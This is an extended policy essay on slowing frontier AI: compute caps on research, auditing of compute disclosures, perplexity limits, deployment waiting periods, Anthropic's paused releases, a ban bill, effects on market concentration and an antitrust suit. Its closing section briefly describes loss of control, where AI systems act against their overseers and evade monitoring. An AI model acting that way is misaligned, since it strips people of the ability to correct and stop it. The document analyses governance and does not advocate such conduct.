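A fixed cap on the share of compute used for research delays progress but does not keep slowing it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. The model rules out runaway progress from better software alone. Under a fixed 15% cap, a developer in this model eventually returns to its old rate of improvement because its total compute is still growing. If total compute quadrupled each year, halving the rate of improvement for good would mean letting research compute only double, so the cap would have to halve every year, from 15% to 7.5% and then to 3.75%.

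*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests combining a hard cap on total research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. A third rule would limit the compute of any single training run, in case a company evaded the other two. The tax would give companies a reason to stay well below the cap.

### Whether auditors could catch cheating

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing needs this kind of audit. An auditor has to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others. Otherwise a company could follow the rule in one data centre and break it in another. The same problem arises with a ban on certain training runs or a required wait before a company uses a model internally.

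Larsen and Dean admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer that reported 15% might be using 21%. By the calculation above, the delay would shrink from about 13 months to about 10, which is a tolerable loss.

Larsen and Dean worry particularly about capabilities work that a company runs on someone else's chips or labels as something else. Managers can do either without lying outright, by gradually talking themselves into generous definitions. Privacy also makes auditing harder, because some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, leaving auditors no transcripts to inspect. To deter false reports, Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures under SB 53, California's AI safety law, and then somewhere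 that false statements carry real liability, such as a company's financial reports.

An international version would be harder because many of the technologies one country would need to check another's compute do not exist yet or have not been tested against a government that wants to cheat.

### Limits on pretraining perplexity

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit on the models themselves. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The perplexity of OpenAI's models has been falling much faster since early 2026, so a freeze now would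 stop much more progress than one in 2023 would have.

In Leicht's terms this is mainly a safety gate, because the limit would lift when researchers reached the milestone. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, that the number does not show which abilities are dangerous, that it leaves out progress after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

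Larsen and colleagues think a shared test text would largely solve the comparison problem, but they add that companies could game the measure. If a model gave no probability at all to the letter Z, a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that, but changes to the way a model divides text are less obvious. Suppose a model's total loss on a phrase is 2, however the developer splits it into tokens. Four short tokens give an average loss of 0.5 and a perplexity of 1.65, while two longer tokens give an average of 1 and a perplexity of 2.72. The developer could therefore make the same model look weaker by using longer tokens. Measuring uncertainty per character would prevent this.

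The bigger gap is that the limit would not cover progress after pretraining. Freezing perplexity at GPT-4o's level would not have stopped o3, which had about the same perplexity and was far more capable. Larsen and colleagues still support such a limit as a first standard, but want it to cover research on pretraining methods as well. Otherwise developers would build up an algorithmic overhang, a stock of methods they had discovered but not yet used.

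A perplexity limit would free few chips for customers, because final pretraining runs use a small part of a developer's compute and the company could move those chips to reinforcement learning. It would mainly help access indirectly, by letting developers who are behind keep training until they reach the same limit. *AI breakout time* describes a similar choice for any freeze, which could either hold each company at its present level or let the followers catch up with the leader.

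### A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, 30 November 2026). Safety and security work can go ahead during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, starting at 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

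What Amodei calls a speed limit works more like an input limit, because it keeps the newest models from doing research without restricting how much better the next model may be. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a wait of about nine months. If a developer finished a strong model every 51 days, roughly the recent pace of closed model releases, a wait of 60 to 90 days would usually keep its newest one or two models out of research. A nine-month wait would keep out the newest five.

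The law would have to define what counts as a new model. Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer could try to stay below that standard by making many small improvements. The law would also need to cover the use of other companies' models, since a developer might do its research with a competitor's newest model while waiting to use its own. Developers could abuse the exemption for safety work, and Lifland and colleagues would drop such exemptions if this proved too easy.

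Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effect on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table compares Lifland's medians for these milestones with Larsen and Dean's estimate for the research cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
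| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Automated AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% research cap from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

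The waits delay the first milestone by roughly one waiting period and the second by not quite two. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which a real law might not achieve. They also come from a group that prefers stricter measures.

The compute cap has more effect at first, but the deployment lag has more effect once AI does most of the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as equally good or slightly better and would ideally use both. Lags also have the political advantage that people who doubt AI can improve itself quickly can accept them, because a lag would impose little burden if they were right.

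A long wait could let the public use a model before its own developer could use it for capabilities research. If a company released a model 30 days after training it and the wait lasted 90 days, outsiders would have it for 60 days before the developer could use it for that research. A hospital would gain from that, but so might a competing laboratory, unless the rule also barred customers from using the model to improve their own models.

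### Anthropic's delayed training run and paused releases

Anthropic is using its delay of at least six weeks before the next pretraining run to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that "A six-week delay is very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. He was referring to commercial competition, since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the run waits. Lifland adds that the model behind this estimate probably understates the effect a little.

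Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic chooses when to start and when to tell the public, and it describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff have also left the main capability teams for safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, including some of the most senior. This reduces the staff working on capabilities, which is not measured under any of the compute rules, and competitors can see whether the people really moved.

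Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve. This works against the waiting period's effect on access, because Anthropic can use a new model to develop the next one two weeks after training it, while the public may still be waiting. Existing models stay on sale, so customers miss only the improvements in new models.

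### Safety gates and the Sanders-Casar bill

Amodei proposes other principles for legislation besides a waiting period. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to testing, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. This safety gate could cause a long delay, a short one or none. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to set stricter rules and that a company should be liable for harm even if it obeyed the law.

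It is hard to decide when a model is safe enough. In August, Lifland and colleagues favoured a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company, as estimated by several independent assessors. They warned that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A cap on everyone's compute gives such a government less room to single out a company. By December the group had turned against using risk-based pacing for now and preferred compute caps.

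Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most drastic restriction. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced AI development" until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The government would also seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

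The trade publication MeriTalk reported that a new agency would review models, monitor them for dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause has no fixed length, because Congress would have to create the agency and the agency would have to write its rules. An opponent could prolong it by holding up appointments or funding.

The bill's definition is also very broad, covering any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An agency could apply that to models already on sale, which would cut off customers' access to them. A narrow reading would leave current models available and free most research chips to serve customers during the pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would attract.

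### More capacity for paying users

The research cap and the customer floor would widen access most directly, by increasing how much work existing models can do for customers. Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff towards inference and new applications, but only if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold. The proposal would not widen access before then.

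More capacity does not necessarily reach more people. In the example disclosure, the compute serving customers grows by a factor of about 2.7. A developer could use it to serve 2.7 times as many people, or to sell its existing customers answers that take 2.7 times as much reasoning. Businesses with large budgets would probably take much of it, because demand already exceeds supply and none of these proposals controls prices. A rule meant to widen access could measure how many people are served or reserve some capacity for schools and small firms, but auditors would have more to check.

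Some proposals would reduce access on purpose. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests taxing the use of powerful models to discourage companies from replacing workers too quickly. Such a tax would work against a 70% customer floor, so a government that wanted both would have to decide which concern to prioritize.

### Compute for universities

Public programmes also give researchers access to computing power, but their machines are small by the standards of frontier developers. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) allocates processors, AI chips, storage and cloud capacity through a national competition with separate technical and scientific reviews. It has to scale applicants' requests to fit the machines available. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, relying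 partly on compute and credits donated by companies. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

The UK's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. At the end of that year, OpenAI had access to about 320 times as much compute. One per cent of the five leading developers' combined compute would have been about 61,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 machines the size of Isambard-AI.

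A slowdown could do a lot for universities if it gave them even a little of the freed compute. Lifland and colleagues' plan would already let a company meet part of its 25% safety share by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. For OpenAI, 25% would have been about 436,000 H100-equivalents. Extending the rule to universities, and to research on subjects other than safety, would only require changing its wording.

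Researchers using donated compute would be working on a company's machines under its terms, and the company might see their results early or prefer projects that did not embarrass it. A public body could allocate the chips instead, as Canada's does, so that the donor doesn't choose the projects. Researchers would also need engineers who can run large experiments, whom companies pay far more than universities can. Credits for using a closed model would be simpler to hand out, but they would only let researchers query it, while chips and an open-weight model would let them examine the model's internals and retrain it.

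### Later release of weights

None of these measures would require a developer to publish a model's weights. A government could add that requirement, for instance by making companies release the weights 12 months after a model goes on sale. At the normal pace of AI development, this would cost developers little, because they earn most of a model's profit in the first few months.

A slowdown would raise that cost. At the recent pace, a year-old model trails the frontier by about 14 ECI points. At half speed it would trail by about 7, and its developer would still be earning substantial income from it. The public would get a better model relative to the frontier, but companies would oppose the rule more strongly. Tying the release to a gap of 14 points instead of a date would protect their income, but at half speed the public would have to wait two years.

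Most users would also have to rent chips to run the largest models, so published weights would help more if the slowdown had made chips cheaper to rent. A developer that has paused new releases because it doubts its misuse filters would object strongly to publishing weights, since anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters.

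## Whether a slowdown would weaken or strengthen the leading companies

A slowdown could let customers do more with today's models and still leave the same few companies in control of the next ones. It would weaken those companies if competitors behind them could keep advancing, but protect them if everyone had to pause. People who disagree about the effect on competition often have different rules in mind.

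### If only the leaders slow down

In the simple model of the gap between leader and follower, both kinds of follower normally stay four months behind. The self-reliant follower makes 0.6 months of progress a month by itself and copies a tenth of the gap. If the leader's pace halves, the follower's own research is already faster than the leader's, and the gap G changes each month by

0.5 − 0.6 − 0.1G

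This is negative for any gap, so the follower draws level, after about 16 months. The dependent follower makes only 0.2 months of progress by itself and copies a fifth of the gap. Its gap shrinks to

G = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 1.5 months

and stays there, because a follower that gets closer has less left to copy.

The 1.5-month gap is measured in progress at the leader's old speed. A leader moving at half speed needs three calendar months to make that much progress, so the dependent follower would match a new closed model three months after its release instead of four. Customers comparing the two models on a given day would see a much smaller difference in quality, but the period in which nobody else can match the leader's model would shrink by only a quarter.

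A complete halt would close the gap much sooner. The self-reliant follower would catch up in about five months and the dependent one in seven or eight. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The model gives a similar result if the gap starts at seven months, the average by which Chinese models have trailed. A follower that each month makes 0.3 months of progress on its own and copies a tenth of the gap would normally stay seven months behind, and after a halt it would catch up in a little over 11 months. A year is therefore a reasonable guess, though the inputs are invented and other values would give eight or fourteen months.

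Short pauses by one company probably matter much less. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, days after Anthropic insisted that its precautions were good enough to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the split could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. OpenAI still took the top ECI score with GPT-6 Astra that autumn. Pausing some work for a few weeks does little to weaken a leader when its rivals are about as far along.

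### Whether a slower frontier is cheaper to reach

A slowdown would also make it cheaper to catch up with the leading companies. Corrigan blames part of the industry's concentration on its "bigger-is-better" approach, which favours companies that can pay for the largest systems. If the best model stopped improving, the cost of matching it would fall every year. Chips become about 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, and Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest that public research makes compute about 1.9 times as effective. Together, these gains would cut the cost by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $380 million in a year and $140 million in two.

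The same change would make room for more companies. In the earlier example, the industry earned enough to support four equal developers. If its earnings doubled while the cost of competing stayed the same, it could support eight. Under the scaling cycle, both figures rise together, so the number of firms need not change.

Some of this would happen without a slowdown, since prices for a given quality of model have been falling quickly for years. A slowdown would mainly make older models more valuable. They would trail the best model by less, so they would be good enough for more customers, who could run them wherever chips are cheapest.

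A lower price of entry would remove only one obstacle, though. Meta and SpaceXAI have the money to reach the top but have never led the ECI. Corrigan also points to the incumbents' control of data and distribution. If several models were about equally good, customers would probably choose the one already in their email, office software or phone, which would favour Google and Microsoft over a newcomer.

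### How a shared slowdown could protect the leaders

If every developer slows to half speed, including the followers, the self-reliant follower makes 0.3 months of progress a month by itself. Its gap settles at (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.1, or two months of old-speed progress, and the dependent follower's gap also settles at two months. At half speed the leader needs four calendar months to make that much progress, so followers would take exactly as long to match a new model as they do now. The difference in quality would be half as large, which should lower the premium a leader can charge, but the leader would also pay for a new generation of models only half as often.

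Being ahead may even become more valuable. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, invokes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for work on how firms innovate to win temporary monopolies. In the basic version of their model, the value of holding the lead is

V = π / (r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit from being ahead, r is the interest rate and λ is the number of times a year that somebody is expected to overtake the leader. Take a profit of $7.2 billion a year and an interest rate of 10%. If rivals overtake the leader every five months on average, λ is 2.4 and the lead is worth about $2.9 billion. If a shared slowdown halves the rate of overtaking, the lead is worth about $5.5 billion.

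The article uses the theory to defend the present market. It argues that the AI industry is highly innovative and has only a few companies, that the prospect of monopoly profit can pay for innovation, and that taking that profit away could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run. This is a fair warning about ordinary antitrust policy, but it is weaker in this debate because people who want to slow frontier AI do not see slower innovation as purely a loss. If a slowdown reduced innovation but left the profits in place, customers would still pay monopoly prices and get less of the innovation those prices are supposed to fund.

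Leaders could also sell the compute they stopped using for research. In Larsen and Dean's example of a research cap, a developer can do about 2.7 times as much work for its customers on the same chips. Its revenue would fall only if prices dropped by more than 63%, and they would probably drop by less because demand for tokens is growing faster than supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers waiting, but a company with many chips and few customers for its models would have to rent the chips out, as SpaceX already does to Anthropic. It would earn money from the chips but fall further behind as a developer.

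The effect of a cap on the leading companies would depend heavily on how it counts compute. A cap of 15% of each developer's compute would have allowed OpenAI about 261,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 92,000, leaving OpenAI with almost three times as much. If the regulator counted all of Google's running chips, Google's allowance would have been about 510,000, against 178,000 for Anthropic. The rule would also have rewarded buying more chips of any kind, since each additional research chip would have required five or six others used for other work.

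A cap of 90,000 chips per company would have had nearly the opposite effect. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would all have had about the same research compute, and smaller developers could have kept growing until they reached the cap. Large companies would object that they had paid for chips they couldn't use as they wished, although they could still sell the capacity. A fixed number of chips is the better rule if a slowdown is meant to reduce concentration, but most published proposals use percentages, partly because a number chosen today would soon be out of date.

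### Compliance costs

Safety rules can protect large companies even when they apply equally to everyone, because a report or an audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed framework would require the developers it covers to publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. If this cost $30 million a year, it would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion and 10% for one that brings in $300 million.

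Anthropic answers that small companies would be exempt. According to an analysis on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare young companies that are not working at the frontier. The framework does this with thresholds that are at first based on compute. These protect startups, but a company bears the full cost as soon as it becomes a serious competitor, and some companies may choose to stay just below the threshold.

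Over time the thresholds would also cover smaller companies. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on a model's capabilities. That makes sense for safety, since a model can be dangerous even if it was cheap to train, but it would bring newcomers under the rules once falling costs let them build strong models. A government could remove most of their disadvantage by paying for the evaluator or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

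Open-weight developers face a harder problem because, however much they spend, they can't withdraw a published model or monitor its users. A rule that requires effective filters against misuse could amount to a ban on publishing strong models, even if no one asked for one. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that frontier companies worry about open weights because open weights threaten their profits, and that if these companies scare governments into forbidding open weights, only "trusted developers" will remain, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. Anthropic says it has never advocated such a ban.

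Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* makes a broader version of this argument. It says that the dominant internet companies grew by using openness, then closed it off to later competitors, and are now bringing the same strategy to AI. This history is a good reason to examine which companies each rule would burden. It fits Google and Meta better than Anthropic and OpenAI, which are too young to have been part of it.

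### The charge of self-interest

Critics were already accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that protect its position before it endorsed pacing. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. In August David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle offices known for their queues. Amodei replied to critics that month in a long post on X, defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and how it talks about risk (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

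The most developed criticism is Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published five days after the September essay. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise any of them later. In particular, the government would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

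Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. An AI evaluator earning a fifth as much as the employees nearby would eventually apply to join them. Karpf prefers a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. A friendly evaluator could distort competition by letting the host company break a limit that its rivals were keeping. Amodei partly answers this in his essay by asking governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators too, which would give the arrangement some legal force.

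Other critics looked at the finances. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. According to The Executive Brief, Jen Zhu Scott, the chief executive of Power Dynamics, attributed Anthropic's interest in a pause to a shortage of compute and energy. Both explanations are plausible because Anthropic was renting chips from a direct competitor and went public in November.

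Still, some of the companies' behavior doesn't fit self-interest. An incumbent that wanted protection would usually ask for a single national rule that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity if it obeys. Amodei asked for neither, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Anthropic also postponed a training run without waiting for competitors. Altman's position is closer to the usual pattern, since he welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements.

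The attacks also conflict. Trump asked why industry leaders would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thinks the rules would protect them. Each could be right about a different rule. Mild requirements that a rich company already meets would help Anthropic, but an indefinite pause with no customers for new models might ruin it. Whether a proposal is sincere or cynical, it can entrench its author or help everybody, so the rule's terms deserve more attention than its author's character.

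### The antitrust suit and the waiver

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for.

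The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Amodei published his essay on 12 September and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with it the same day. They trace the coordination to the July statement, whose signatories mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They object to a private agreement among competitors, but not to a company slowing down by its own decision, companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, or a request for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues on safety grounds that AI will spin out of control if self-serving deals between powerful companies govern it.

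American law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion, even when they have a good purpose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had barred its members from competing on price. The engineers said that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A 1969 case concerned the pace of technology. The US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies would say their case is the reverse, since they want more time to make a product safe, but the engineers also defended their rule on safety grounds.

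The subscribers have to prove two difficult things. The first is that there was an agreement, because four executives who said similar things in public may have shared an opinion. The second is that the subscribers suffered an injury. The record ECI score rose from 161 in June to 174 in November, so they were getting better models faster than before. They could reply that progress would have been faster still without an agreement, but a court would have to estimate how much faster.

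The companies had not commented when Huamani reported the suit the day after it was filed. Defendants in such cases usually spend the first months seeking dismissal, before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so a decision on the merits is probably a long way off. Another case suggests that subscribers can lose at this stage. A federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud, though Microsoft failed to move the dispute into arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). That claim concerned a supplier's contract, while the pacing suit alleges an agreement between direct competitors, which courts generally judge more harshly.

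Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, writing that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by Huamani. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start its safety work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an exemption from antitrust law.

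Hawley's worry is reasonable, because a conversation about safety can easily turn into one about release dates. A careful waiver could let companies share test results, warnings and safety methods while each still decided alone when to release, what to charge and how much to spend on research. But it wouldn't allow them to agree on pace, which they can't easily do without government help. The waiver would also have to come from Congress. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute a particular arrangement, but subscribers could still sue, and successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

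A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, since it would not depend on the companies agreeing to it. It would also open the terms to public debate, giving smaller rivals at least a chance to object.

### Who the rule covers and what it limits

The table uses the gap model to estimate how many calendar months a follower would take to match a new closed model under several kinds of slowdown, once the gap has settled. In the rows with less copying, a crackdown on distillation and other leaks halves the share of the gap that followers can copy each month.

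| Who moves at half speed | Self-reliant follower | Dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 months | 4 months |
| Leaders only | Draws level after about 16 months | 3 months |
| Everyone | 4 months | 4 months |
| Leaders only, with less copying | Draws level after about 22 months | 6 months |
| Everyone, with less copying | 8 months | 8 months |

The fourth row matters because Anthropic has asked for both pacing and a crackdown on distillation. If followers depend heavily on copying, the two together would give the leaders a longer period without competition than they have today, even though only the leaders had slowed down. Followers that don't depend on copying would still catch up, but later. The combined effect on competition therefore depends partly on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation, which nobody has measured.

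A limit on all American companies, and only them, would combine the second and third rows. American developers of open-weight models would slow down along with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could continue as far as their chip supply allowed. The leaders would lose ground mainly to Chinese companies. Bessent and Sacks fear this outcome, but it could be good for customers everywhere. American cloud companies would still earn money by running the Chinese models, so the leading model developers could weaken while the cloud companies did not.

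An international agreement would come closest to the third row. It would remove the objection about China and preserve most of the existing order, including the American lead. Governments that wanted it to reduce concentration would have to add a rule for that purpose, such as a fixed number of research chips per company or a ceiling on capability that lets followers continue until they reach it. Under a ceiling, followers would eventually catch up whatever their research ability, because the leaders could not go past it. A ceiling would do the most for competition, but it has a drawback for safety, since many companies would end up with models at the limit.

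Public rankings would be most misleading under limits on releases. Suppose leaders keep improving their models at full speed but release nothing new for six months, and followers can copy only half as much as before because they never see the newest models' outputs. After six months, both the self-reliant and the dependent follower would have passed the leaders' best public model. But they would be 5.1 and 5.9 months behind the leaders' best private models, further than when they started. The market would look open in public rankings until the leaders released the models they had held back.

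Sacks criticised the June restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic for another reason, writing that the way to win the AI race was to be pro-innovation and that the country would depart from that strategy "at our peril", as quoted by Axios. A release limit deprives the leaders of income at first, but whether it weakens them for long depends on how much cash they have to fund research while they wait.

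### Whether open-weight models cut off the money for scaling

Every developer's budget depends on the margin it can earn before competitors catch up. Dean Ball argues that a model must earn back its cost within a few months, which implies that strong open-weight models threaten the scaling cycle. If customers can get nearly the same quality for the cost of running the chips, they won't pay enough to finance the next model. On this view, open weights would slow the frontier even without a rule requiring it, and a slowdown imposed only on the leaders would weaken them further by letting the cheap models get closer.

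The size of the effect depends on how long each new model stays ahead. In the earlier example, a new model earned $600 million a month while it was ahead and $100 million a month afterwards. If a dependent follower matches it in three months instead of four, the developer loses $500 million per model. If everyone slows equally, the developer loses nothing from a shorter lead, although a smaller difference in quality would probably force it to lower its price. If a follower catches up permanently, the developer no longer earns $600 million in any month.

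Lambert's observations about buyers suggest that this would take a while. Some customers, including Lambert, want the best model available, while others want a cheap one that works. The first group funds frontier development. Open-weight models mostly draw customers from the second, which the leaders already serve with cheap models of their own. But a slowdown could also change the first group's behaviour, because customers who have been upgrading every few months for new capabilities have less reason to pay for the best model when nothing better arrives.

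There is some evidence that open-weight models have not cut off the leading companies' revenue so far. Anthropic's revenue and compute spending grew very quickly in 2026, even as Chinese open-weight models got better and cheaper, because demand was growing fast enough for both to expand. Ball's argument would be much stronger in a market that had stopped growing, where new demand would not make up for the customers the leaders lost to open-weight models.

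Google's advertising income would protect it in a price war, so competition from open-weight models could reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI and increase the relative strength of the companies that own the chips. If the goal is to have more independent frontier developers, that would be a loss even if prices fell.

### If the money runs out

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that an AI bust like the one that hit the railways could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler 2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*). After the financial panic of 1893, companies owning about a quarter of American railway track went into receivership. The track was still useful, and the people who had money during the crisis ended up owning it. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined the companies,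 and by 1906 about seven groups controlled two-thirds of the network.

In AI, too, companies have bought expensive equipment on the promise of future income. Axios calls the buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and says that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to it. The smaller cloud companies look most vulnerable. CoreWeave depends on one customer for most of its revenue, and if that customer stopped renewing its contracts, CoreWeave would still have large obligations but few customers for its many chips. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could use income from their other businesses to buy the machines cheaply.

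The concentration index for chip owners rises by 2*ab* when two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge. If Google bought Oracle's chips in a crisis, Microsoft bought CoreWeave's and Amazon bought xAI's, the index would rise by the sum of 2*ab* for the three pairs.

| Purchase | Calculation | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys Oracle's chips | 2 × 25 × 5 | 250 |
| Microsoft buys CoreWeave's chips | 2 × 17 × 4.25 | 145 |
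| Amazon buys xAI's chips | 2 × 12.5 × 2.75 | 69 |
| **Total** | | **464** |

The index was between about 1,250 and 1,350 at the end of 2025. These three sales would raise it to between 1,700 and 1,800, about where American regulators begin to call a market highly concentrated. The rental market would be even more concentrated. Among model developers, the harm to competition would depend on the buyer. If Amazon bought Anthropic, the number of frontier developers would stay the same but one fewer would be independent of the hyperscalers, whereas a sale to Google would reduce the total by one.

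Cheap chips would also help newcomers, if they could get them. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies built their businesses on fibre-optic cable that bankrupt companies had laid, which was available at very low prices. Chips lose value much faster than cable, so a university or startup would need to rent them within a year or two of a crash to benefit much.

A slowdown that capped research but let companies sell more to customers could make a bust less likely, because their chips would start earning money sooner. A long ban on releases would make a bust more likely, because a developer would keep paying for chips while its existing models lost value to competitors. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone come to $15 billion a year. A bust could also happen without a deliberate slowdown, since investors were already doubting in the autumn of 2026 that revenue would justify the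 spending.

Wheeler's point about timing applies in either case. Competition authorities find it hard to block the sale of a failing company when the alternative is closure, and the richest buyer is usually the one they least want to win. They could prepare by deciding which purchases they would refuse and by giving universities, public cloud programmes and smaller firms a chance to bid for the company's chips. A government that was already limiting research compute would know how many chips each company had, so it would have less excuse for being unprepared.

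## Whether a slowdown would reduce the risks from advanced AI

Slowing down would reduce some of AI's risks much more than others because those risks have different causes. A slowdown could be worthwhile even if it kept the same few companies in charge, as long as it made AI safer. It could also make AI more dangerous if it let many other companies catch up.

### How a slowdown affects each risk

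In the September essay, Amodei listed loss of control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as risks. In January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had also called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they run large data centres, train the strongest models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

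Loss of control is the risk most directly connected to the speed of AI development. It means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop them. Preventing it depends on researchers learning to align and monitor models before the models can evade control.

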